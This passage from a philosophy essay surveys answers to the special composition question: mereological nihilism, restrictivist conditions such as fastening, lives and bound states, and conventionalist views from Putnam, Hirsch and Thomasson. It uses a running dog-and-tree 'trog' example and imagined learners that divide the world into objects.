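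Physics may also need something like wholes. In general relativity, physicists usually define the distance between two points as the length of the shortest path between them, and a path contains infinitely many points. If the path is a whole with points as parts, then the fundamental theory needs the notion of "part" after all. Sider calls this the most formidable argument against him. He replies that a path can be a set of points instead, and that we need sets anyway for the mathematics in physics. He admits that this softens his nihilism, since he could now say that tables exist and are sets of particles. And if Hartry Field's project of doing physics without sets succeeded in general, Sider's argument for nihilism would fail, because Field uses parthood in place of sets. The case against composite objects therefore depends partly on unfinished work in the foundations of mathematics, and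 Sider himself calls it tentative.

### Puzzles without parts

Nihilists also claim to get rid of some old puzzles. One is that a statue and its lump of bronze seem to be two things, yet fill exactly the same space. For a nihilist there is no statue and no lump of bronze, so there is nothing to explain. The Encyclopedia objects that denying every ordinary object is much more extreme than the rival solutions.

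*Mereological Nihilism and Puzzles about Material Objects* contains a better objection. Its thesis is that parthood doesn't cause the trouble in any of these puzzles, so each can be reconstructed using only simples, which are things without parts. Suppose that a simple could be large and soft, and that someone moulded one into the shape of Napoleon. If she then squashed it, the simple would survive and the statue apparently would not. A nihilist can't solve this puzzle by denying that composite objects exist, because the example doesn't contain any. She needs another solution, which should also work for the bronze. If the thesis is right, the puzzles give us little reason to be nihilists.

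### People, and matter without smallest parts

René Descartes thought that each of us can be certain of our own existence. If I exist and I'm not a simple, then nihilism is false. Van Inwagen, as Sider reads him, allows that "there is a table" requires only some simples in the right arrangement, but thinks that "I am thinking" requires a single thing that thinks. Sider questions this difference, since many particles standing in the right relations might together do what we describe as one person's thinking. He adds that a nihilist needn't be a materialist, because the particles might stand in irreducibly mental relations to one another.

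This reply shows that nihilists can give an account of thinking, but not that the account is true. Sider is right that a feeling of unity might come from many things acting together. But a nihilist still has to hold that, in the fundamental sense, nobody has ever felt anything, even though feeling has occurred. I suspect that is the main reason so many philosophers who are willing to deny that tables exist still accept that people do.

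Sider also has to answer an objection he once raised himself, that matter might be endlessly divisible. Lewis called matter whose every part has further parts "gunk". If the world were made of gunk, there would be neither tables nor simples arranged tablewise, so the nihilist's paraphrases would fail along with ordinary sentences about tables.

One argument for gunk is that physicists keep finding smaller things. They took molecules to be the smallest, then atoms, then protons, neutrons and electrons, and then quarks and their relatives. Sider thinks four cases are too few to support a conclusion about infinity. One might as well argue that there are infinitely many people because for each person we have observed there is someone taller. He takes an argument by Frank Arntzenius more seriously. Arntzenius argues that a physics of gunky space would eliminate some distinctions that make no difference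 to the laws of nature. Sider says he would become less confident in nihilism if we found evidence for gunk.

Other philosophers argue that claims of metaphysics are necessarily true if they are true at all, so nihilism is false if gunk is even possible. But it seems just as possible that nihilism is true, and the same reasoning would then prove that it is. Sider adds that nobody tries to refute an unproved conjecture in mathematics by saying that it might have been false. Merricks says that if all matter were gunk, he would accept some redundant objects at some small scale and still deny that gloves exist, even though he couldn't say where to draw the line.

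A nihilist who is worried about gunk could hold that the whole world is a simple. Schaffer discusses this view, called existence monism, in *From Nihilism to Monism*. It says that the world is the only concrete object and has no parts. The garden is then not a part of the world, and "there is a dog by the tree" describes what the world is like in a certain place, much as "it is raining in Leeds" does without mentioning any object that rains. According to the Encyclopedia, Schaffer argues that nihilists need existence monism to account for properties of a whole that do not follow from its parts, such as those of entangled systems in quantum physics, where the state of several particles together is more than the states of each. Others reply that many simples can have such a property jointly. Schaffer does not believe in existence monism himself and calls it crazy, but Terence Horgan and Matjaž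 Potrč have defended it.

### Dogwise or trogwise

Tallant (2013), in *Against mereological nihilism*, asks nihilists when simples are arranged tablewise. He calls this the special arrangement question, and argues that existing answers fail and that the obvious repairs undermine the reasons for being a nihilist. Merricks's explanation doesn't answer it. To know whether some simples would compose a table if there were tables, we need to know what it takes to compose a table, which is close to the question nihilists hoped to avoid.

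But the nihilist's version is easier in one respect. If a table comes into existence when its legs go on, then a vague rule for tables seems to make it vague how many things there are. A nihilist counts the same simples before and after. She can let "arranged tablewise" be as vague as "bald", and let the people who make and buy tables decide when it applies. But she can't then say that the phrase picks out anything special about the world, and "arranged trogwise" makes just as much sense. Nihilo could have taught a second tribe of minions to say "there is a trog" whenever some simples arranged dogwise were near some arranged treewise, and by the standards of their own lessons they would speak as correctly as the first tribe.

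For a thorough nihilist, no carving into composite objects is literally true, so learners can't agree by all finding the composite objects that really exist. They can still agree about arrangements. Suppose there are only six simples, three arranged dogwise and three arranged treewise. As with the six blocks, a universalist counts 63 things and a nihilist counts six. But both recognise the same 57 ways of choosing two or more simples, and a learner may respond to any of these groups as a unit. If one learner responds to the dogwise three and the treewise three, and another responds only to all six together, they disagree. The nihilist can measure how much by comparing the lists of groups each learner responds to, as a universalist would.

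The same holds over time. A dog takes in and loses simples whenever it breathes, so a learner that follows it behind the trunk is following a series of slightly different groups. Two learners can agree or disagree about which later group continues the earlier one. Merricks thinks convention partly settles this for statues, but not for people.

The nihilist can't say that learners see dogs because there are dogs, so she has to add a selection premise to predict that they will favour dogwise arrangements. She might say that learners group simples that move together. When a dog runs away from a tree, the simples in its head and tail move together while those in the trunk stay put, so a learner that treated the dog and trunk as a unit, a trog, would wrongly expect the trunk to follow. This premise mentions only simples and how they move, and a learner with other interests might not group simples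 this way. If a machine's only task were to sound an alarm whenever a dog came near a tree, it could do so by responding to trogwise arrangements alone.

Merricks's own view shows that a list of the objects that exist does little to explain which things people single out. He accepts that dogs exist but denies that trees do, yet people single out trees as readily as dogs. This wouldn't surprise him. When Jonathan Lowe suggested that most everyday objects have causal powers of their own, Merricks replied that it would be a "stunning" coincidence if our ordinary ways of dividing up the world matched where new causal powers appear.

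## Restrictivism: only some collections make up an object

Merricks accepts dogs but not trees. Most people would like to accept both and still reject trogs, which is a restrictivist view. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls common sense a very compelling reason to accept some restrictivist view. Iron girders compose the Eiffel Tower and limestone blocks compose the Great Pyramid, but surely nothing has just the tower and the pyramid as its parts. It is hard to say why the girders compose an object when the tower and the pyramid don't.

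Korman (2020), in *Objects*, defends a version of restrictivism that he calls conservatism, on which there are dogs, tree trunks and statues but no trogs. His reason is that there seem to be dogs when we look, and there seem to be no trogs when we think about it. This gives him a verdict on each case but not the general rule that most restrictivists have sought.

### Touching, sticking and melting together

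Van Inwagen first considered the condition that things compose an object when and only when they touch. On this view, two people who shake hands create a new object, which vanishes when they let go. The condition is also too strict. Markosian points out that the subatomic particles in ordinary solid things do not touch one another, so taken literally, even girders would not count as objects.

Perhaps things must be fastened together to make up an object. Van Inwagen counts two things as fastened if only a few of the ways forces might push or pull them would separate them without damage. Two people shaking hands are not ordinarily fastened, but he imagines that their hands become paralysed during the handshake. They are then fastened, yet there still seem to be just two people. Van Inwagen says the paralysis adds nothing to the world's furniture and "has merely diminished its capacity to be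 re-arranged" (quoted in Calosi 2022, *The Bound State Answer to the Special Composition Question*).

He also tried stronger bonds, up to fusing things until no boundary remains between them. But two people joined by an unbreakable glue would still be just two people, and would not make up a further object. Scattered objects raise the opposite problem, because their parts don't touch. A bikini has two separate pieces, and the United States includes Hawaii. Requiring a stronger bond would still exclude these objects, and requiring a weaker one would again count two people shaking hands as making up an object. So changing the required strength reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other.

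Markosian thinks van Inwagen rejected fastening too quickly, since accepting an odd object made of two people is better than denying that there are any tables. But he argues that because fastening comes in degrees, it would be arbitrary to say that things fastened to degree 0.5 compose something and things fastened very slightly less do not. He also argues that if we drop the requirement of contact, a cow and her newborn calf will count as fastened because they are so unwilling to be parted. This example is weaker, because a strong enough pull in almost any direction would part them unharmed.

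### Lives

Van Inwagen concluded that two or more things compose something only when their activity constitutes a life. As expected, the dog and the tree then count as objects and the trog does not, because a dog's life and a tree's life do not add up to a third life. His answer also covers persistence, which most answers to the special composition question leave open. An organism exists for exactly as long as its life goes on.

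But under this condition the fence, the kennel and the stones don't exist, and neither does any planet or star. Van Inwagen calls this consequence "the denial", according to the Encyclopedia. The condition also seems to rule out the dog's tail, since the particles in the tail take part in the dog's life and have no separate life of their own. The cells in the tail are alive, so the dog can have cells as parts without having a tail. Van Inwagen can paraphrase talk of fences as nihilists do, but then he has given up most of what made restrictivism attractive.

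Lives also have vague boundaries. On van Inwagen's view, a particle deep in your brain might be part of you to degree 1, and one you have just inhaled only to degree 0.1. Markosian rejects vague composition and counts this as a second fatal objection to the view, after its implication that there are no stars or bicycles.

### A different condition for each kind

Cement turns bricks into a house but doesn't turn people into anything. This suggests that the condition depends on what is being joined, so that cells have to be related in one way to compose an animal and bricks in another way to compose a house. Philosophers call such answers series-style, because they consist of a list:

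> The xs compose something if and only if they are F<sub>1</sub>s related by R<sub>1</sub>, or F<sub>2</sub>s related by R<sub>2</sub>, or … F<sub>n</sub>s related by R<sub>n</sub>.

Jay Rosenberg hoped that the sciences would fill in the list, with physics describing how particles make atoms and chemistry how atoms make molecules. Markosian finds this puzzling, since a correct answer has to be necessarily true and the sciences study how things happen to be. That objection needs more support, because many philosophers think that water is necessarily H<sub>2</sub>O, and chemists discovered that.

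Van Inwagen had a more technical objection. Suppose that, on the list, cells compose organs when R<sub>1</sub> relates them, and organs compose animals when R<sub>2</sub> relates them. A cell is then part of a heart, and the heart is part of a dog. But the list includes no condition under which cells compose a dog, so the cell apparently isn't part of the dog. According to the Encyclopedia, Silva (2013) showed that a series-style answer need not have this consequence. One obvious repair is to add a line to the list for cells that compose organs that in turn compose an animal.

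Markosian also complained in 1998 that nobody had ever written down a plausible list. That complaint is no longer fair, because Carmichael (2015), in *Toward a Commonsense Answer to the Special Composition Question*, proposes a series-style answer that he says fits common sense much better than its rivals, and defends it against van Inwagen. But a list can fit our judgements without explaining why it includes some entries and not others, and a critic will suspect that someone wrote it by consulting those judgements.

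### No condition at all

Markosian thinks there is no condition to find, because facts about composition are brute. He argues for this by elimination. Nihilism and universalism conflict with what seems obvious to him, and every condition that anyone had proposed was obscure, had counterexamples, or made composition vague. So the special composition question has no true, informative and finitely long answer. (He adds "finitely long" because an endless list could in principle go through the possible cases one at a time.)

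Terence Horgan accepts that explanation has to stop somewhere, but cannot believe that it stops at thousands of separate facts about which things compose something. Markosian replies that some facts must be brute, and that facts about composition are good candidates because we grasp the idea of composition easily, recognise clear cases of things that do and don't compose something, and have failed to explain why they do or don't.

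He defends sharp cut-offs by comparing them to a row of people, each barely taller than the last, that begins with a left-hander of five feet and ends with a right-hander of seven feet. Somewhere in the row a left-hander stands next to a right-hander of almost the same height, and nobody finds this strange, because height doesn't make people left-handed. Likewise, he says, closeness and fastening don't make things compose an object. But we accept this change in the row because we assume that something else explains left-handedness. If nothing did, the change would be as strange as the cut-offs in composition.

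Markosian's theory does make some old puzzles easy to solve. Philosophers use the name Tib for all of the cat Tibbles except her tail. If Tibbles loses her tail, she and Tib will fill the same space and have the same parts, so they will seem to be one thing, although they were two before. Markosian says that Tib did not exist while Tibbles had her tail, and that there is no reason why it didn't. But any philosopher could deny the existence of any troublesome object in the same way.

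He also says he would give up the view if someone found a condition without these faults. Since then, some philosophers have looked for such a condition in physics.

### Bound states

McKenzie and Muller (2016), in *Bound States and the Special Composition Question*, propose that things compose something when they interact and are in a common bound state. Moving things have kinetic energy, which is positive. Things that attract each other also have potential energy, which physicists usually set at zero when the things are very far apart, so it is negative when they are closer. If the total energy is below zero, the things are bound, because they don't have enough energy to separate. When a proton and an electron are bound, they compose a hydrogen atom. If the electron gains enough energy to escape, only the two particles are left.

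The same condition applies to quarks, cats and galaxies, so no list is needed. It also draws a sharp line, at zero, which seems to avoid vague composition. Calosi replies that it is easy to find a precise condition. "They all have negative charge" is just as precise, and nobody thinks it determines when things make up an object.

As first stated, the proposal faces van Inwagen's problem about parts of parts. Quarks are bound together in a proton, and the proton is bound to an electron, but the force that binds the quarks doesn't act on the electron. McKenzie and Muller count a quark as part of the atom because a chain of direct parts leads from one to the other. *In Defence of Ordinary Objects and a Naturalistic Answer* (Waechter and Ladyman 2019) puts the chain into the condition itself, so that things compose an object at a time if and only if, roughly, they form a chain of bound states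 at that time. Waechter and Ladyman claim that this covers all the ordinary composite objects on the Swadesh list, a list of basic words with counterparts in virtually every language.

The condition is definite enough to test on the things in the garden. The dog and the tree both meet it, since their particles would fly apart if they weren't bound. But the dog's left half also meets it, and so does the tree together with the soil that clings to its roots. The condition therefore doesn't distinguish the dog from the many other bound things that overlap it.

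We can test for a trog by treating the dog and the tree as two small balls of 20 and 2,000 kilograms, two metres apart. Their gravitational potential energy is about minus 1.3 millionths of a joule. A dog walking at a metre a second has 10 joules of kinetic energy, so the total energy is well above zero and there is no trog. But if the dog lies still, the total falls just below zero. Taken literally, the definition then implies that there is a trog until the dog moves faster than about 0.4 millimetres a second.

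McKenzie and Muller presumably don't intend this. They accept that the jacket and trousers of a suit are not in a bound state, although a suit on a hanger would pass the same test if it were taken literally. So they must mean to ignore very weak attractions. But then they need to set a threshold, and any threshold will look as arbitrary as Markosian's 0.5.

If the dog is tied to the tree, it can't get away without breaking the lead, which takes energy, just as the electron needs energy to leave the proton. The tree is bound to the lead and the lead to the dog, so the three appear to form a chain of bound states and to compose something. The collar only surrounds the dog's neck, but that doesn't seem to matter, because the links of an iron chain only surround one another, and a chain ought to count as an object if a fence does. The case therefore raises the same problem as van Inwagen's paralysed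 handshake. Calosi suggests that the bound-state condition may just be a way of making fastening precise. That would answer Markosian's complaint that nobody knows what fastening is, but not van Inwagen's objection.

A heap of dry sand is not an object on this view if we ignore weak attractions. Each grain is an object, but the Earth's gravity and friction hold the heap together, not any strong pull between the grains. If water makes the grains stick, they compose a sandcastle. Some people will accept that heaps aren't objects. It is harder to accept that the dry grains and the Earth together compose an object, which they do on this view because they all lie in the Earth's gravitational well. The same goes for the dog, the tree and the Earth. Calosi uses the example of a trout-turkey, made of the front half of a trout and the back half of a turkey. The two halves don't compose anything on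 this view, although they do together with the Earth.

He also doubts that McKenzie and Muller can dismiss suits by calling them conventional. They would also have to dismiss bikinis, packs of cards and tea sets, and he thinks each dismissal needs an argument. For the cards, the argument can't be that they are not in a bound state, because the dispute is over whether things must be in a bound state to make up an object.

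te Vrugt (2021), in *The Mereology of Thermodynamic Equilibrium*, takes a different condition from physics. Put a hot box and a cold box in thermal contact, meaning that they can exchange heat, and isolate them from everything else. They will reach the same temperature. The law behind this prediction says that any isolated system settles into a unique state of equilibrium. Neither box is isolated from the other, so to apply the law physicists treat the two boxes as one system, and te Vrugt concludes that there is such a system. A nihilist could try restating the law so that it describes several things jointly. For a restrictivist, the trouble is that the condition admits so much. A warm dog and a cool tree exchange a little heat by radiation, so there seems to be a trog after all, and te Vrugt acknowledges that if everything is in thermal contact, his principle leads to universalism.

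### Snowballs and snowdiscalls

A restrictivist might give up on general conditions and just accept snowballs while rejecting stranger things. Ernest Sosa invented the snowdiscall to test this attitude. A snowdiscall is made of snow, has some shape between a ball and a disc, and can survive taking on all and only the shapes in that range, so a round one survives being flattened into a disc but not being packed into a brick. Sosa observed that we can avoid snowdiscalls by denying that there are snowballs either, or by holding that objects exist only relative to a conceptual scheme. Korman, in *Strange Kinds, Familiar Kinds, and the Charge of Arbitrariness*, notes that these options leave out the natural view that there simply are snowballs and aren't any snowdiscalls.

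The argument against the natural view has two premises. The first is that no difference between snowballs and snowdiscalls could explain why only snowballs exist. The second is that, without such a difference, it is objectionably arbitrary to accept one and reject the other.

Korman denies the first premise. One of the two differences he offers is that people have often meant to make snowballs, but to his knowledge nobody has ever meant to make a snowdiscall. To show that intentions matter, he imagines a meteoroid that random collisions have knocked into the exact shape of a statue. Intuitively, the collisions haven't created a new object that the next collision might destroy, whereas a sculptor would have. But if intentions are what matter, someone with some snow might be able to create the first snowdiscall by meaning to make one. Korman leaves open what limits this power has. He also admits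 that his view makes artefacts depend on minds, though only for their creation.

Korman's other answer is better. A snowball may just be a round clump of snow, as a toddler is just a child of a certain age. When you flatten a snowball, it stops being a snowball but the clump still exists, just as the person still exists when a toddler grows up. Korman doesn't object to clumps with a shape between a ball and a disc. He rejects only the supposed further object that would stop existing if the snow were shaped into a brick. This explains the difference between the two cases without appealing to what people find familiar.

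Snowdiscalls raise a question about persistence, however, and a universalist could reject them too, so scattered objects test restricted composition more directly. If there is a solar system, why isn't there an object made of Korman's nose and the Eiffel Tower? Korman answers that the solar system keeps its form through its own internal forces, and that gravity marks its boundary. He adds that a conservative could instead admit that the nose and the tower also form a system, or hold that "the solar system" names many things rather than one. He doesn't think he has to explain why such differences matter, just as we can tell that contrary evidence stops someone's true belief from being knowledge before we know why it does.

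That is a reasonable defence against the charge of arbitrariness, but we can't use it to decide new cases. deRosset (2019), in *What is Conservatism?*, shares many of Korman's judgements and asks what makes an object ordinary. The answer can't be that ordinary people believe in it, because most have never heard of Pando, a stand of 47,000 aspen trunks in Utah that some biologists count as a single organism. The answer also can't be that its parts are connected, because the territory of Russia includes Kaliningrad, which is cut off from the rest.

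deRosset's most awkward example for Korman is the physical system made up of the matter of the dog and the trunk. It has a mass, an electrical charge and a centre of gravity, and deRosset regards its existence as settled science. It may not be a trog, since the dog may not be identical to its matter, but Korman denies that there is any object made of all that matter. deRosset recommends a more liberal view, guided by common sense but open to correction by science. He says this stops short of universalism because no physical system includes both a dog and a symphony. But it's hard to see which collections of material things his view would exclude, since one can calculate a centre of mass for any of them.

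### What a learner would have to detect

If there are dogs and trees but no trogs, a learner that treats a dog and a tree as two objects is right, and one that treats them as a single object is mistaken. Restrictivists can make this criticism, but universalists and nihilists can't. Restrictivism combined with the selection premise, that learners are sensitive to whatever condition marks off the real objects, also predicts that learners with different designs will converge. They should agree because they are responding to the same facts, just as two good thermometers agree because they are responding to the same temperature.

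What different learners should agree about depends on the condition for making up an object. If the things must be fastened together or in a bound state, a learner that can pull at them should be better at picking out objects than one that sees only still photographs. Once both know that the lead is tied, they should treat the dog, the lead and the tree as one object, and a learner that counted only three separate things would be missing an object. But the dog's left half is also bound, as is the tree with its soil, so two learners could both respond to bound states and still pick out different collections.

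If things make up an object only when they make up a living thing, learners should all pick out dogs and trees and ignore fences. People clearly don't ignore fences. So, as with Merricks, the objects van Inwagen accepts don't explain which things people single out, and he has no reason to expect other learners to find them.

A series-style answer predicts agreement only among learners that can already tell the kinds apart. A learner that could not yet tell bricks from people might see two people stuck together and treat them like two bricks. If creative intentions decide whether there is a statue, a learner also needs to know the history of the thing in front of it. The sculptor's statue and the meteoroid could match in every detail, so two learners that only looked at them would agree with each other and be wrong about one.

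If composition is brute, there is nothing for a learner to be sensitive to. As with Dorr's plates, everything would look the same whether or not the particles composed a dog, unless the dog did something that they didn't. Markosian allows that composition may never vary without some difference in how things are arranged, which would give a learner a pattern to look for, but he denies that any finite rule captures it. Anyone who gave the learner examples of real and unreal objects would have to consult their own intuitions, so a learner trained on those examples would agree with us because it had copied us. Markosian also concedes that his theory is compatible with facts about composition as strange as anything universalists believe. So if brute composition is true and very different learners all single out dogs, something other than the facts about composition must explain their agreement,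 and it would be luck that dogs exist.

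## Conventionalism: objects depend on concepts, responses or language

Conventionalism holds that people's ways of dividing up the world help to settle which objects there are. The view is attractive because, if it is true, it is no coincidence that people single out dogs and that dogs exist. But philosophers often conflate it with two claims about language, which need different arguments.

Nelson Goodman, Alan Sidelle, Iris Einheuser and Achille Varzi have defended versions of the view that objects, or at least their boundaries, depend on minds. Hilary Putnam and Eli Hirsch claim that people who give rival answers about composition can all be right, because they mean different things by "there is". Amie Thomasson claims that whether there are tables follows from the meaning of "table" and undisputed facts, such as how particles are arranged.

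A claim about language needn't imply that objects depend on people. If English speakers began to use "leg" for tails as well, "dogs have five legs" would become true, but no dog would change. *Ontological Realism* (Sider 2009) defends the debate about composition against philosophers who think it is misguided but agree with Sider that the world is the way it is whatever concepts people have.

### Three objects or seven

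Putnam's best-known example is a world with just three individuals in it. One speaker, named after the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, says that it contains three objects. Another, the "Polish logician", believes that any things have a sum. Like the universalist, she counts 2<sup>3</sup> − 1 = 7 objects: the three individuals, the three sums of two individuals, and the sum of all three. Putnam thought that no fact settles which number is right, since each speaker is right given how they use "object".

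Suppose that x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub> are white all over and x<sub>3</sub> is black all over. The logician can easily translate what Carnap says by taking him to be talking only about things without proper parts. His "There are exactly three objects" becomes "There are exactly three objects that have no proper parts", which she accepts.

Carnap has a harder job, because he thinks there are only three objects and so can't take the logician to be talking about a larger range. He has to translate whole sentences instead. When she says "Something is partly white and partly black", he can take her to mean "Something is white and something is black". If every individual is one colour all over, the two sentences are true in exactly the same circumstances.

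Sider discusses a more general method, which replaces "something" with "some things". "Something has x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub> as parts but not x<sub>3</sub>" becomes "There are some things that include x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub> but not x<sub>3</sub>". Other sentences require a more complex translation. The logician can truly say that most objects have more than one individual as a part, since four of her seven do. Carnap has to say that most ways of choosing one or more individuals involve choosing more than one, so he is counting choices rather than individuals.

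Neither speaker has to accept these translations. If two people disagree about whether geese live by the bank because one means a river bank and the other a financial one, they will stop arguing once someone points this out. But the logician won't agree that she meant only that something is white and something is black. She will say that Carnap has left out the further object that is both white and black, so the translation is what Sider calls "hostile".

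Putnam's example doesn't establish much by itself. If the two speakers mean the same thing by "object", they contradict each other and at most one of them is right. If they mean different things, both can be right, which is no more surprising than it was with the geese. To draw a conclusion about ontology, we need a reason to think that they mean different things and that neither meaning is better for describing the world.

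### The argument from charity

In *Physical-Object Ontology, Verbal Disputes, and Common Sense*, Hirsch (2005) describes a woman who insisted that a drinking glass is a kind of cup. He imagines a whole community that talks as she does. Their word "cup" is best interpreted as covering any vessel designed for drinking, so "a glass is a cup" is true when they say it. The only real question between her and Hirsch is which of the two languages is English, so he calls the dispute verbal.

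Hirsch interprets the community this way because of the principle of charity, which says that, other things being equal, we should interpret people so that most of what they agree on is true or at least reasonable. He gives special weight to what people report when something is in plain view, and to simple claims that anyone who understood the words would get right. If the community meant by "cup" what we mean, its members would be getting both kinds of claim wrong for no reason.

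Interpreting speakers charitably doesn't make every dispute verbal. One of Hirsch's friends claims that a ball thrown into the air hits the ground much faster than it left the hand. He would take this back after a few experiments, and so would a community of people like him. An interpretation on which they had been right all along would make them wrong to change their minds, so the friend is mistaken about physics rather than using words differently.

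Hirsch then applies the method to two metaphysicians. Roderick Chisholm held that no object can survive the replacement of any of its parts. David Lewis held that any things at all compose an object, including temporal parts of different things. Suppose a brown pencil is on the table and a pink rubber ball is on the floor. People in a community that talks like Lewis all accept the sentence "Something in the room is first brown and later pink", because an early part of the pencil and a later part of the ball compose such a thing, while people in a community that talks like Chisholm all reject it.

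If the two communities meant the same thing, one of them would be grossly mistaken about what is in front of them. Hirsch argues that each should interpret the other more charitably. Lewis's community can take the others to use "something" for a limited range of things that excludes the object made of pencil and ball. Chisholm's community can take the disputed sentence to mean "First something in the room is brown, and later something in the room is pink", which nobody denies. More generally, Chisholm's community can count a disputed sentence as true in Lewis's language if it follows from undisputed facts together with Lewis's principles about fusions and temporal parts, treating those principles as rules of the language rather than as false beliefs.

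The weak point in Hirsch's argument is his assumption that all the arguments have been made and nobody in either community would retract anything. He allows that before this stage the disputes may not be verbal in his sense. But actual metaphysicians do retract claims. Sider gave up universalism for nihilism, much as Hirsch's friend might give up his claim after an experiment. Hirsch may be right about where the debate will end up, but that is a prediction about philosophers, and they haven't yet settled on final positions.

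Hirsch applies the argument only to objects we can see, and he doubts that someone who rejects sets could translate a believer's claims about sets so that they come out true. He also doesn't claim that the dispute over whether there are any simples is verbal. So a nihilist and a universalist who both accept simples may be disagreeing only about words, while the dispute over whether matter is endlessly divisible may still be real.

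Hirsch thinks ordinary English should settle verbal disputes. Ordinary speakers say that there are dogs and trees but don't accept that there are trogs, so he thinks we should say the same. He therefore agrees with restrictivists about which objects exist, but he doesn't need a tidy condition for composition, since nobody expects the rules of a natural language to be tidy. He answers the argument from vagueness in the same way. He rejects the premise that composition is never indeterminate, because it is false in ordinary English.

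The review of *Quantifier Variance and Realism* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews separates two claims in Hirsch's work. One is quantifier variance, the view that "there is" could have had any of several meanings, none metaphysically privileged. The other is that each side in these debates speaks the truth in its own language. Someone could accept quantifier variance and still think that nihilists and universalists, who all learned English from the same sorts of people, mean the same thing and disagree. *Ontological Disagreements, Reference, and Charity* raises the possibility that Hirsch's account fails by its own principle of charity, because the people he interprets believe they are arguing about the world, and it isn't obviously charitable to tell them they are not.

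### Whether one meaning fits the world best

Sider replies that alternative meanings for "there is" are easy to construct, and that their existence proves nothing. Suppose a perfectly logical man has an opinion on every question and believes that robots are stealing his luggage. We could read every sentence as if it began "According to this man". "There are robots that steal luggage" would then be true, and the ordinary rules of logic would still work, because he believes everything that follows from his beliefs. Yet nobody thinks that this meaning is as good as ours. For Sider, the important question is whether one meaning of "there is" fits the structure of the world better than its rivals do.

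Sider explains structure with Goodman's word "grue". Roughly, a thing is grue if it is green before some chosen future date or blue from then on, and "bleen" is the same with the colours swapped. People who described everything as grue or bleen could do so without saying anything false, but Sider thinks they would be missing something. Similarly, he thinks electrons belong together in a way that a random collection of electrons, buildings and dinner jackets does not. Goodman held that any two things share some property, and that we attend to some shared properties and ignore others only because of facts about us. Sider finds this unbelievable, and most scientists would probably agree with him about electrons.

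More controversially, he extends the idea from words like "electron" to words like "something". He thinks the fact that something is human and the fact that something is in North America are really alike, because in each case something is a certain way. He also argues that logical notions have proved indispensable in everyday and scientific theories, which is the sort of reason we have for thinking that "electron" picks out a real division.

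But everyone in the debate uses "something" according to the same rules of inference. From "Fido barks", Carnap, the Polish logician, Chisholm and Lewis will all infer "Something barks". The success of logic in science supports those shared rules, but it is much less clear how it could favour one of the rival meanings that fit them. Sider could say that a theory with a single basic notion of existence is simpler than one that treats several as equally basic, but that is a reason only for people who already accept his view that such simplicity is a guide to the truth.

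If he is right that there is a best meaning, nihilists and universalists could agree to use "there is" in that sense, even if ordinary English speakers don't, and they would then have something real to disagree about. *Against Parthood* relied on this idea when it allowed that "There are chairs" might be true in ordinary English. *Sider's Ontologese Introduction Instructions* (2018) argues that his instructions for adopting the new language would fail if a speaker's old language were different enough from it, and that natural languages may be that different. The instructions might fail because someone who announces that she means absolutely everything has to say so in the language she already speaks.

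Even if "there is" has a best meaning, that meaning wouldn't determine which objects to single out. Sider points out that the fusion of the coins in our pockets and the Eiffel Tower could exist in that sense and still be a thoroughly unnatural object.

### Tables without metaphysics

Thomasson's approach is sometimes called easy ontology. Anyone who has mastered the word "table" knows roughly when it applies, and it applies wherever particles are arranged tablewise. There are particles arranged tablewise, so there are tables. On this view, someone who accepts the particles and still wonders whether there is a table is like someone who has bought a left glove and a matching right glove and wonders whether he has also bought a pair.

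Sider considers a similar line of thought, without attributing it to Thomasson, and argues that no definition of "table" can establish that tables exist. If we define a table as a collection of simples arranged tablewise, then any such collection is a table, but it doesn't follow that there are any such collections, and a nihilist will deny that there are. We could instead define the whole sentence "There are tables" to mean that some simples are arranged tablewise. But then the word "tables" would have no meaning of its own in that sentence, just as "nine" has none in "canine".

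He adds that the word "table" can't explain why Lewis and a nihilist disagree about how many things there are in a world with just two simples.

An easy ontologist can answer that a rule for using a word need not be a definition. We teach children "table" by showing them when to say it, without first getting them to believe in collections. As for the world with two simples, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Thomasson considers the special composition question unanswerable. This fits her approach, because the bare word "thing" has no rule of application like the one for "table". She can therefore insist that there are tables without saying how many things there are.

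This approach admits new objects very easily, however. We could introduce the word "trog" with the rule that it applies whenever a dog is near a tree, and then there would be trogs. A universalist could accept that, but some other rules should worry everyone. Suppose that "dogbane" applies wherever there is grass, and that by definition nothing is a dogbane unless it has destroyed every dog. We could then infer from the existence of a lawn that there are no dogs. An easy ontologist has to rule out words like this, most naturally by requiring that a new word never let us infer anything new about matters we could already describe. That requirement seems reasonable, and "trog" satisfies it.

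### Mountains and minds

Unlike the views above, conventionalism in the stricter sense makes objects such as tables depend on people. Sidelle thinks that stuff exists independently of us, but that our conventions determine which changes in it count as the end of a statue or a tree. Varzi is mainly concerned with boundaries. The surface of a stone looks like a sharp natural edge, but at a small enough scale there is only a swarm of particles with gaps between them, and the line we draw around the swarm may be more like a national border than we suppose.

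The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone can think ordinary objects are all mind-dependent and still accept just the ones that most people accept. Conventionalism differs in its explanation of why those objects exist. The obvious objection is that many of them, such as mountains, existed long before anyone had concepts of them.

Conventionalists reply that something can depend on our conventions in this way and still have existed before we did. Geologists decided where the Jurassic period ends, and could have drawn the line a little earlier or later, but it still ended well over a hundred million years before there were geologists. Einheuser makes this more exact by distinguishing the underlying stuff of the world from our way of carving it. When we ask what there would have been without people, we normally imagine different stuff but still carve it our way, so there would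 still have been mountains. We get a world without mountains only if we keep the stuff the same and imagine a different carving, which isn't what anyone ordinarily means by the question.

This answers the objection as stated, but the test is easy to pass. Sider observes that the grue things would have turned bleen on the chosen date even if people had never existed. Nobody concludes that the change from grue to bleen is part of the world's own structure. So the conventionalist can agree that mountains predate minds, and the realist can still ask whether the division between the mountain and the plain is more like the one between green and blue or the one between grue and bleen.

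The other main objection is that people are objects too. If there are no objects until someone divides up the world, there is nobody to do the dividing. A conventionalist could exempt people, as Merricks does in his argument that baseballs don't exist. But dogs also divide up their surroundings, so they would need exempting too, and a view that exempts every creature with a mind leaves out a large part of what it was meant to explain.

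A better reply is that there must be thinking before there can be concepts, but this thinking may not require a thinker with boundaries of its own. A conventionalist can borrow the nihilist's account of thinking as something that many particles do together, and add that our concepts determine where one person stops and another begins. This works only if the particles themselves don't depend on concepts, because otherwise nothing is left to do the thinking. The view is therefore much easier to defend as a claim about composite objects than as a claim about all objects. Even then, it shares the nihilist's difficulty in explaining how there can be thinking without a thinker.

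### Things that strike us as one

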